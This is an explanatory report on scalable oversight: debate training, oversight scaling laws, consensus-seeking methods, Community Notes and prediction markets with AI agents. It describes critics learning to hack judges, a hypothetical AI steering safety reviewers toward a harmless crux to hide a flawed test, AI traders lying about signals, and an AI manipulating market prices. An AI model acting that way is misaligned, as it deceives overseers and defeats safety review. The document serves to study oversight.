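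Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the experiments to the tasks and models. Wells and colleagues used easier problems that their model, Qwen3-30B, could already mostly solve and judge. They limited how much it could reason, probably to leave it room to improve. The DeepMind model could still improve a lot at both solving the problems and criticising solutions.

The rules may matter just as much. In the DeepMind experiment, critics lost reward for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. The two teams therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers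 restrict the players.

A strict word limit can prevent a critic from making a good objection as well as a bad one, because a subtle error may take several paragraphs to explain. A critic reviewing the safety report in the invented case might have to explain in 150 words why a test that looks sound is misleading. Critics also still behaved badly under the limits, writing in capitals and quibbling over the wording of problems. In some runs, the researchers had told the critic to put truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to behave like critics without that instruction.

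Another test suggests that the judge was part of the problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the true answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely, or too erratically, for the critic to learn what would persuade it. Debate therefore works only if the critic can convince the judge of the errors it finds.

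It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without training any models. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, logic and formal mathematics problems, and 50 critiques of each solution. To imitate the pressure of training, they selected the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. On the coding and mathematics problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic largely prevented the drop. Selecting the most effective critiques brought no significant further gain.

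In preliminary runs at DeepMind, however, training a generator against a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment's method can find only tricks that the model already uses occasionally, whereas training can gradually teach it new ones. A fixed critic may therefore be enough at first but fail once the generator has learned tricks that the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also used so few problems that its method could have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

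### When the gap in ability grows

All these experiments used judges that were not much weaker than the debaters. DeepMind's judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself, compared with about 75% for the generator at its best. The gap between people and a much more capable AI system could be far wider.

To estimate how oversight changes with the gap, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated *D* points below an opponent has this chance of winning:

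1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Researchers measured each model's general ability by its Chatbot Arena rating. They then had models play four games in which one side supervises (in debate, the judge) and the other tries to defeat the supervision. They gave each model a separate rating for each role. When the ratings differ by 400 points, the weaker player wins one time in eleven.

They used these ratings to calculate the chance of success when trusted models supervise stronger ones in stages. Each newly trusted model supervises the next, and every stage has to succeed.

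| Game | Chance of success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden traitor in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden malicious function in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI system's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The chance of success fell further when the supervised system was stronger. Debate did best, at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would pick the right side of a single two-sided debate half the time. A company could not rely on a process with that success rate to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

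In debate, more capable judges were more accurate, although on one of the four sets of questions they did little better than weaker ones. More capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. These results are encouraging, but the simulated crisis followed much the same pattern and still had the lowest chance of success. Engels and colleagues also used debaters that had not been trained to win. In the later training experiments, critics became much better at exploiting a judge whose own ability stayed the same. Trained debaters could therefore make the chance of success fall faster than these ratings predict.

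### From mathematics to questions without an answer key

Mathematics is useful for these experiments because researchers can compare a model's reward with its real accuracy. A training method that fails in mathematics will probably also fail where mistakes are harder to see, but success in mathematics is weaker evidence that the method will work elsewhere. A judge can check a disputed line of algebra, but it may have no similar way to decide whether a test was realistic or whether an experiment supports a broad conclusion. It may then rely more on how convincing each argument sounds.

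Mathematics may also make debate look worse in one respect. The DeepMind judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. A critic could expose a real error, and the judge would still have to work out whether the answer was correct. In research reviews, the reasoning is often what matters, so finding the error might be enough.

Tricks for fooling a judge also seem to transfer more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, models that learned from the true answers did much worse on new problems, while models that learned from the judge's verdicts lost much less of their ability to earn reward. They suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable mistakes on many kinds of question, whereas each mathematical problem requires its own knowledge. A model might therefore learn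 a trick on a few badly judged tasks and use it on many others.

For questions without clear answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training with small models and using a much stronger AI judge in place of an answer key. This would reveal when the trained model exploited mistakes that only the weaker judge made, but not when it exploited mistakes that both judges made. AI models often share mistakes, as the results on AI juries showed. If a company used debate to train the system that writes its safety reports, a rising reward could mean the reports were becoming more accurate or only more convincing, and the stronger judge might not be able to tell which.

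## Can disagreements be settled by seeking agreement instead of a winner?

In a debate, neither side can concede, so a debater that discovers halfway through that its opponent is right must keep arguing, and the judge has to pick between them. In several other methods, the parties work out together why they disagree and settle the matter themselves if they can, which leaves the judge less to do. Depending on the method, they look either for a fact that would resolve the dispute or for a statement that both sides will accept. The second goal is easier because people can accept a false statement.

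### Finding what would change both minds

"Double crux" is a technique for two people who disagree and want to find out who is right. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit organisation that teaches reasoning skills. Each person looks for the cruxes of their own view, which are beliefs that would change their mind about the main question if they were false. They compare these until they find a point they disagree on that is a crux for both of them. They then discuss only that point, and check it if they can.

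Suppose one human expert in the invented case thinks the new model is safe because it passed its tests, but would change her mind if she learned that the model had detected it was being tested. The other expert suspects that it had, and would change his mind if he learned that it hadn't. They can therefore stop arguing about safety in general and search the model's written reasoning for signs that it detected the tests.

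Some pairs of people have no such point. Someone who believes the model is safe for ten small, separate reasons will barely change their view if they lose any one of them. The technique also depends on both people honestly saying what would change their minds. CFAR described the core idea as fairly settled but its execution as still changing. In *Double Crux*, a handbook chapter on the technique, Sabien calls his own account "preliminary/tentative".

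Scientists have a more formal method called adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and state what each theory predicts before anyone collects the data. The Cogitate Consortium ran a large one on two theories of consciousness and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system are connected and arises mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Supporters of both theories helped register the predictions and what each outcome would mean. The consortium then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

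Both theories made important predictions that turned out to be wrong. According to the first, areas at the back of the brain should have stayed synchronised while a person saw an image, but they did not. According to the second, there should have been a burst of activity when the image disappeared, but it was mostly missing. Leading supporters of both theories went on defending them, but the collaboration did produce evidence that neither side could dismiss as the work of its opponents. An AI company and its critics could do something similar by agreeing, before the safety tests, which results would count against releasing a model.

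### AI systems that may change their answers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, adapted these ideas to AI systems supervised by a weaker judge:

1. Two strong models, the consultants, separately answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. The procedure continues only if their answers differ.
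2. Each consultant reads the other's reasoning and lists every specific conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it says which side has the stronger argument.
3. Each consultant keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree, for at most five turns. If they never agree, the remaining conflicts should show the judge where the crux lies.
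5. The judge reads the final answers and reasoning. It confirms or overrides an agreed answer, or chooses between two different ones.

The questions came from three sets written to be hard for experts: GPQA (biology, physics and chemistry), SuperGPQA (285 graduate-level disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (more than 100 subjects). The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The researchers used 620 disputes in which exactly one consultant started with the right answer, so picking one of the two answers at random would be right half the time. On average, the judges were right 62.1% of the time after the collaborative procedure and 49.2% after a standard debate.

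| Consultants | Judge alone | Debate | Two separate cases, no exchange | Collaborative procedure | Stronger consultant's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

A judge who always accepted the stronger consultant's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with the collaborative procedure. But a judge may not know which consultant is stronger, so Jiang and colleagues also tested disputes in which each consultant was right about half the time. The collaborative procedure beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, averaging about 59% accuracy against 42%. This is better evidence that the exchange itself helped, since following either consultant would have given only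 about 50%.

The benefit depended on the models and the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer in only about 35% of the balanced disputes, because they usually agreed on the wrong one. With these two models as consultants, the procedure did better than debate only for the weakest of three judges. For the two stronger judges, debate was ahead by about three points.

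The judge had almost no influence on the results. If the judge accepts whatever the consultants agree on, its accuracy is roughly

P(consultants agree on the right answer) + *q* × P(consultants still disagree)

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side of an open dispute. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the consultants still disagreed at the end of only 12 of 619 disputes, or about 2%. The judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of the other 607. Replacing a judge that tossed a coin in those 12 disputes with a perfect one would have raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. The procedure is meant to hand the judge a narrow question it can settle, but in this experiment the consultants almost never left it one.

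Jiang and colleagues also prove that the procedure beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants are well calibrated. They measure calibration by β, the average squared gap between a consultant's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Both consultants end on the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8β, a bound that is above zero only when β is below 0.125. Averaged over all their moves, the four consultants scored between 0.24 and 0.27, compared with 0.25 for a consultant that always claimed 50% confidence.

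### A participant that does not want the truth found

All of this assumes that the consultants are trying to find the right answer. Jiang and colleagues say that a dishonest model would harm debate and their own collaborative procedure about equally, but their results suggest that it would harm the collaborative procedure more. There, the dishonest side can persuade the honest one, and the judge then sees two experts in agreement, whereas in a debate the honest side cannot give in, so the judge always hears the objection.

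Some models give in easily. GPT-4o adopted the other consultant's answer in 86% of its recorded moves, and in 36% it gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Its partner was not trying to deceive it. A dishonest partner might get it to accept a wrong answer by doing little more than refusing to change its own.

An AI system could also steer the discussion towards a harmless crux. Suppose the system that wrote the safety report knows that the test environment was unrealistic. It could suggest that the dispute depends on whether the company ran enough tests, then help the reviewers confirm that it did. The reviewers would be satisfied without having examined the test environment.

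In the experiment that came closest to testing this, researchers told one consultant to flatter the other party and seek quick agreement. With GPT-4o as the flatterer, the number of correct verdicts on 126 questions rose from 85 to 86. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agreeable consultant is much less of a threat than one with a false answer to defend. As a precaution, a third model could attack every agreed answer before the judge accepts it, which would bring back a form of debate.

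### Writing a statement that a group can accept

When reviewers disagree about values rather than facts, they may still find a decision they can all accept. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published an AI mediator for such disputes. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a valid rule is one that everyone affected could accept in a rational discussion.

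Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the predicted rankings are counted as votes in an election. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised drafts in the same way, and the participants choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

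The election uses the Schulze method, which picks the draft that would beat every other draft in a two-way vote, if there is one. Suppose the five reviewers in the invented case consider three draft statements: release the model, run a limited trial, or delay. Two reviewers rank them in that order and two in the reverse order. The fifth ranks the trial first and delay second. The trial wins because it beats each alternative by three votes to two, even though only one reviewer ranked it first.

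Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports that more than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations and that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided after the process. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority opinions somewhat more than a proportional weight.

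These figures measure endorsement, not accuracy. The voting-age question may have no correct answer. But if all five reviewers wrongly believed that the safety tests were valid, the machine would probably write that they were, and the reviewers would endorse that statement.

Critics cited by Zaghouani object to seeking agreement even when a disagreement is only about values, because a statement that everyone accepts can hide a conflict they care about. He proposes that every group statement include a line naming the remaining conflicts, and that participants be able to challenge each clause and trace it to the contributions behind it.

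### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a programme on the social media site X, applies a similar idea to claims of fact. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the software counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then models each rating as a sum:

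rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates these numbers together by finding the values that best reproduce the ratings. It receives no information about anyone's politics, but the viewpoints it finds closely match the divide between left and right. The last term accounts for the support a note gets because it suits one camp. The note's "quality" is the support that remains, and X displays the note if this exceeds a threshold, originally 0.40.

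Suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. The baseline is 0.30, nobody is unusually lenient, and everyone rates both of these notes as either helpful or not helpful:

| | Left: found it helpful | Right: found it helpful | All raters | Quality | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 10% | 82% | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0 |

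For note A, the left's average rating is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1.00 and the right's is 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.10. A simple vote would favour note A, but X displays only note B. The larger camp's size gives it no advantage, because quality here depends on an average that weights the two camps equally, not on the average of all 100 raters.

The real software also pulls its estimates towards zero, so in practice a note needs about ten ratings to score highly. A separate filter holds back notes whose early support comes mainly from one side, even if most of their ratings are positive.

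The notes that X displays seem fairly reliable. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Vaccines have good published sources, though, so accuracy may be lower on other subjects. The paper also cites evidence that reposts of a misleading post fall by 46% once it has a note.

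The rule is slow and leaves most notes unseen. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, found that X had displayed only 8.9% of the notes written by people. Most notes never got enough suitable ratings for a verdict. Those that did took a median of about six hours to get one, by which time many people may have seen the post.

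### When AI systems write the notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs (2025)* proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rated them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Over the next seven months, AI systems wrote 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those that X displayed, according to the R Street Institute. Among notes that received a verdict, raters accepted 88.8% of those written by AI and 68.5% of those written by people.

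The AI share then grew quickly. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts together wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues, who belong to the Community Notes team, report that a single system built by the team produced 52% of visible notes in June. By September 2026, X was displaying 86% more notes a day than a year earlier.

Much of this is extra coverage. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a person, and 30% had none proposed by an AI system. Miller and colleagues take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. But some of those posts may never have attracted a volunteer willing to write a note.

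Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The system submitted its notes later than people did, so the AI notes collected fewer ratings and X displayed them 13.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the human notes. To correct for this, the researchers compared individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre and on the left scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while raters on the right scored them about 0.01 higher.

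Raters can also give reasons for their ratings, and they praised AI notes more often than human ones for good sources and neutral language. Raters who had reservations about a note called AI notes "incorrect" 24.0% of the time and human notes 22.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. They were more likely to say that an AI note was not needed, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI writer's advantage therefore seems to come from its tone and sources, with no sign that raters found it more accurate.

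This matters because the largest AI writer learns from the raters' approval. Miller and colleagues trained one of its models on what people had found helpful. Other models predict whether raters will accept a draft and discard those that seem likely to fail. Once a note is public, another model monitors its ratings and can delete it after as few as three ratings. The researchers measured approval, speed and the number of ratings used, but did not check whether the AI notes were true.

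Training a writer on the volunteers' approval could therefore lead to judge hacking. The bridging rule offers some protection, because a trick that sways only one camp raises a note's slant score more than its quality score. But a note could still get a higher quality score through a trick that works on everyone, such as citing an impressive source that doesn't support the claim.

### Mistakes that both sides share

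A rule based only on ratings cannot separate true claims that both camps accept from false ones. If 80% of each camp believes a false claim, a note repeating it can score the same as note B, and X will display it. If a true note contradicts something that one camp firmly believes, its ratings can resemble note A's, and it will stay hidden. Raising the threshold hides more of these true notes but does little to stop a falsehood that both camps accept.

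The other arrangements have the same weakness. Two people looking for a double crux examine only the points they disagree on, so they may never question an assumption they share. The two AI consultants stop as soon as they agree, whether or not their answer is right.

In the invented case, a company might require support from both its own staff and its outside critics before releasing the model. Reviewers who simply favoured their own side could not then approve the release alone. But both groups could still approve a dangerous release if they made the same mistake. And if only the outside critics believed the expert who had seen the failed test, the warning would look like one side's opinion.

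## Can markets draw out what people and AI agents know?

In the invented case, the expert who saw the failed test has to persuade the other reviewers before the warning has any effect. In a prediction market, the expert could instead buy a contract that pays £1 if the new model causes a serious incident within a year of its release, and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 30p and the expert puts the chance of an incident at 50%, it is worth 50p to them, so they expect to gain 20p by buying it. A colleague who puts the chance at 10% expects to gain 20p by selling one. Their trades move the price until nobody wants to trade further, and the final price serves as the group's probability.

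### Paying for honest probabilities

An organiser needs only a payment formula to get one person's probability, but many obvious formulas encourage exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *p*, and the organiser pays £*p* if the event happens and £(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 80% can expect to earn £0.68 on average by reporting 80%, but £0.80 by reporting 100%.

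Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln(*p*) if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. If the forecaster's true belief is *q*, their expected score is

*q* ln(*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The expected score is highest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance expects a score of −0.50 for saying 80%, −0.59 for saying 60% and −0.64 for saying 95%. The scores are never positive, so the organiser adds a fixed fee to make forecasting worthwhile.

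The squared gap between the forecast and the outcome works as a penalty in the same way. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that its expected value is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), so reporting *p* when you believe *q* raises the expected penalty by (*p* − *q*)². They warn against judging forecasters by their trading profits, because someone with accurate probabilities can still lose money by betting too much or at the wrong time. They cite a trial in which six leading AI models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, while losses on its rival Polymarket averaged 1.1%.

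### A market that always has someone to trade with

An ordinary market needs a buyer and a seller at the same time, and a panel of five reviewers may not include both. The economist Robin Hanson dealt with this by turning the logarithmic rule into an automated market maker, a program that will always trade at a price set by a formula. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes it as a way to get estimates from individuals or groups.

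The program sells "yes" shares, which pay £1 if the event happens, and "no" shares, which pay £1 if it doesn't. When traders hold *q*₁ yes shares and *q*₂ no shares, the program calculates

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

Anyone who trades pays the amount by which the trade raises *C*. The current price of a yes share is

e^(*q*₁/*b*) / (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

The operator chooses *b*. The larger it is, the more shares a trader must buy to move the price.

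Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50p. A trader who believes the chance is 80% should buy until the price reaches 80p. That happens when e^(*q*₁/100) is 4, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so she buys 100 ln 4, or about 138.6 shares. They cost 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2, or about £91.6. If the event happens, she gains £47.0, and if it doesn't, she loses the £91.6. Her expected gain is

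0.8 × 138.6 − 91.6 = £19.3

She would expect to gain £16.7 if she stopped at 70p and £14.8 if she went on to 90p, so she does best by moving the price to her true belief.

A trader's gain or loss is *b* times the difference between the logarithmic score of the price she sets and that of the price before her trade. In effect, each trader pays the previous trader's score and receives their own. When many people trade in turn, the payments between them cancel, and the operator pays only for the improvement from the first price to the last. A group therefore costs the operator no more than an individual would.

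When the price starts at 50p, the operator can lose at most *b* ln 2, which is £69.3 here. The loss approaches that limit as traders push the price of the correct outcome towards £1, so the operator is in effect paying for information. Setting *b* at 10 would limit the loss to £6.9, but the trader in the example would then expect to earn just £1.9, which is little reward for careful research.

### When a price can reveal what traders jointly know

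Traders may try to hide what they know so that they can profit from it later. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) proves that for a broad class of contracts, which Ostrovsky calls "separable", the price still approaches the value that someone with all the traders' information would put on the contract. The proof assumes that every trader plays the best strategy available given what the others do.

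A contract is not separable if traders can get stuck at a wrong price. More exactly, it is not separable if, for some shared starting belief, every trader would value it at the same price whatever their private information, even though its true value varies. The earlier contract on whether two coins match is not separable, because each trader sees only one coin and values the contract at 50p however that coin landed.

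A contract that pays only if both coins show heads is separable. If it starts at 25p, a trader who sees heads buys until the price is 50p, and one who sees tails sells until it is close to zero, so the other trader can tell from the price how that coin landed. Ostrovsky showed that any contract that pays in exactly one possible state of the world is separable. An organiser could therefore answer the matching question by opening one contract for two heads and another for two tails, then adding their prices. But a question that depended on 30 yes-or-no facts in this way could need hundreds of millions of contracts.

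The theorem also requires ideal traders. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found, in theory and in an experiment, that separable contracts can fail when some traders have only vague beliefs about the odds and dislike that uncertainty. The starting price, which contains no information, can then affect the result. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) add that a small change in what the traders privately know can make a separable contract non-separable.

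### Three AI traders with private signals

AI systems now rival the best human forecasters when they work alone, but in a market they must also work out what others know from how those others trade. Galanis (2026) tested this in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, using 1,772 markets run with Hanson's market maker, with *b* set at 100. In each market, three AI agents, starting with £1,000 each, took turns trading a contract on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed a million. Each signal was equally likely to be yes or no, and every agent knew the rule connecting the signals to the answer.

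| Level | Each trader sees | The contract pays if | Actual signals | Median final price of the correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two signals, a different pair each | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5 |

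All four contracts are separable, so ideal traders would have reached the right answer every time. At the easy level, the first trader sees a yes and calculates a 75% chance that at least one of the other signals is yes, so it moves the price to 0.75. If it had seen a no, it would have moved the price to 0.25. The second trader can therefore infer the first signal from the price, combine it with its own yes, and move the price to 1.

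The very hard level is a version of a well-known logic puzzle in which people must deduce the colour of their own hats. The three signals are A, B and C. The first trader sees that B and C are both yes. The contract then pays only if A is no, so the trader sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both been no, it would have set the price at 0, so everyone now knows that at least one of them is yes. The second trader sees A and C, and leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been no, the second trader would have known that B was yes and could have worked out the answer. The third trader, who sees A and B, should therefore infer from the unchanged price that C is yes, which means that all three signals are yes and the contract is worthless.

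The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked them about it separately, but none seemed to recognise it while trading. The median very hard market ended at 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and 30.3% of these markets ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer.

Galanis used only one combination of signals at each level, so the effect of difficulty is hard to separate from luck. The least capable teams drifted towards a "yes" price of about 0.75 at both the hard and very hard levels, although yes was right only at the hard level. Some of their apparent success there may therefore have come from a general tendency to buy.

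### Talking without sharing

In half the markets, the agents could post public comments. If they had all stated their signals honestly, each would have known the answer, but comments made no significant difference to accuracy. Allowing nine rounds of trading instead of three made no significant difference either, and neither did telling the agents to plan for their profits over the whole market instead of the current round. Galanis calculated that the experiment would have detected a moderate effect of comments or the number of rounds on the average error, but only a large effect of the planning instruction. The starting price made no difference on average, although it affected the worst of the very hard markets.

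The agents' private explanations averaged 83.5 words, and their public comments averaged 40. Length alone doesn't prove that an agent was hiding something, so Galanis also had an AI judge mark whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Agents withheld their signal or lied about it more often at the three harder levels than at the easy one.

This secrecy was not part of a good long-term plan. An agent loses nothing by revealing its signal after its last trade, yet the first and second traders became little or no more open after theirs. Honest comments became more common in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets where everyone knew trading would continue after round 6. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents what the first set had shown, including that comments did not affect accuracy. Prices did not improve, and the agents became more secretive.

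A market rewards people for keeping information to themselves until they have traded on it. In the invented case, the expert who saw the failed test would earn most by buying quietly before explaining what they saw, whereas in a discussion they could have told everyone immediately. The company might learn from the price that something was wrong, but not what to fix.

### More capable models and human traders

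In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how many ended within 0.1 of the right answer, alongside the results for the four most capable teams from January.

| Level | Best January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

At the very hard level, the newer models were no better at finding the answer than the earlier ones. They were confidently wrong in 10.4% of markets, compared with 30.3% for all the January teams, but 66.0% of their markets ended near 0.5. A price of 0.5 would be safer for a company than a confident mistake, but the company couldn't tell from it whether the traders knew nothing or jointly had the answer without realising it.

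People have similar trouble with this kind of reasoning. In a 2001 laboratory version of the puzzle, nearly everyone acted as theory predicts in the simplest case, but far fewer did when the puzzle required more steps. Galanis also cites a 2015 study in which Terri Kneeland estimated that 93% of participants acted rationally, but only 22% could reason correctly four levels deep about what others would do.

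Laboratory markets with human traders have also had mixed results. In 1988 Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder found that traders pooled their private information in some markets but not in others. Pooling worked, for example, when the market offered a separate contract for every possible state. A 2021 analysis of 664 experimental markets by Page and Siemroth found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. None of these studies tested people and AI agents in the same markets, so they do not show which are better at pooling information.

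The AI agents' mistakes also lost them money. If every market had reached the right answer, they would have gained an average of £25 each at the operator's expense. Instead, they lost an average of £46 each. Human traders who kept losing like this would probably leave.

### Thin trading and manipulation

Hanson's market maker ensures that anyone can trade, but traders may still choose not to. *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes markets in which trained programs buy shares only if they have enough information. An earlier market of this kind predicted whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Its traders bet on only about a third of the findings, and its predictions for those were right 89.4% of the time. The other findings had no useful price, and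 they may well have been harder to predict.

A few well-informed traders may matter more to a market's accuracy than the crowd does. Galanis cites a 2024 study of real prediction markets that used the logarithmic rule. Only a small minority of traders appeared to be well informed, and markets that included them made better forecasts than those that did not.

Someone who cares more about the price than about the profit can also distort a market. Many economists expected other traders to correct such distortions quickly, since they can profit from doing so. In a 1998 experiment at racetracks, the effect of large random bets vanished within about 20 minutes.

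Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found much longer-lasting effects. They chose 817 markets on Manifold, a platform whose currency users could convert only into charitable donations. In each market, they randomly pushed the price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5 points or did nothing. Each push cost at most about $2. The gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down started at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after 30 days. After 60 days, it was 5.9 points in the markets that were still open.

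Other traders undid the pushes faster in busier markets. After a week, they had reversed 33% of the price change in markets with more traders than the median, compared with 17% in the rest. They had reversed 47% where Metaculus offered a separate estimate for the same question, compared with 23% elsewhere, although that difference could be due to chance. In the researchers' smaller test of 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, prices again moved only part of the way back over the six days with complete data.

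The pushes may have lasted because traders treat the price as evidence. A trader who sees an unexplained rise may reasonably suspect that somebody knows something. Markets depend on such inferences, as Galanis's experiment shows, but the same inferences can let a manipulator's bet change what other people believe. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that larger pushes would have been less convincing. Their markets were also small, averaging 27 traders, so a market with millions of dollars at stake may recover better.

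Moving the price slightly is also cheap under Hanson's formula. If the true chance of an event is 50% and *b* is 100, someone who moves the price from 50p to 55p expects to lose only about 50p, while someone who moves it to 80p expects to lose about £22. A manager or an AI system that wanted the new model released, and had money to trade, could afford to make its risk look a few percentage points lower. Several traders working together could share the cost.

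### Who decides what happened

Every contract needs someone to rule on whether the event occurred. In the invented case, the traders might disagree about whether an incident was "serious", or whether the model caused it. A trader with a large position would then gain more from influencing the ruling than from making a good forecast. Some questions, such as whether a model is secretly scheming, may never get a ruling.

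*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how two large prediction markets settle outcomes. Kalshi's staff check each outcome against a source named in advance, and a committee handles unclear cases. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone states the outcome and puts down a deposit. The statement stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period, from two hours to two days. About 1.5% of statements are challenged, and holders of UMA's digital tokens then vote on the answer. Voters counted as wrong lose some of their tokens. UMA's designers intended that buying enough votes to control the result would cost more than anyone could gain from it.

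Kota tested whether panels of AI models could make these rulings. Three fairly cheap models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, were given the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already closed. A vote that combined their separate answers, with more weight for confident ones, matched Kalshi's ruling 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. When the models could read one another's answers and revise their own, the panel's figure fell to about 76%, lower than for any of the models alone. Kota attributes this to models abandoning right answers after reading confident wrong ones.

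The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the three votes counted as only about 1.3 to 1.5 independent votes. The panels were right more than 92% of the time on questions about sports and finance but less than 67% on questions about cryptocurrencies and individual companies. Questions about a company's safety incidents would probably be more like the second group, because reports would be incomplete and people could argue about the wording.

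Kota proposes letting the panel settle a contract only when all three models agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. On these questions, the panel would have settled 47% of the contracts and matched Kalshi on 97.9% of them, leaving about 12 wrong payouts among roughly 560 contracts. Kota drew the rule from the same results, so it may do less well on new questions. The test also used Kalshi's rulings as the answer key, so it can't show how often a panel would have corrected a bad ruling.

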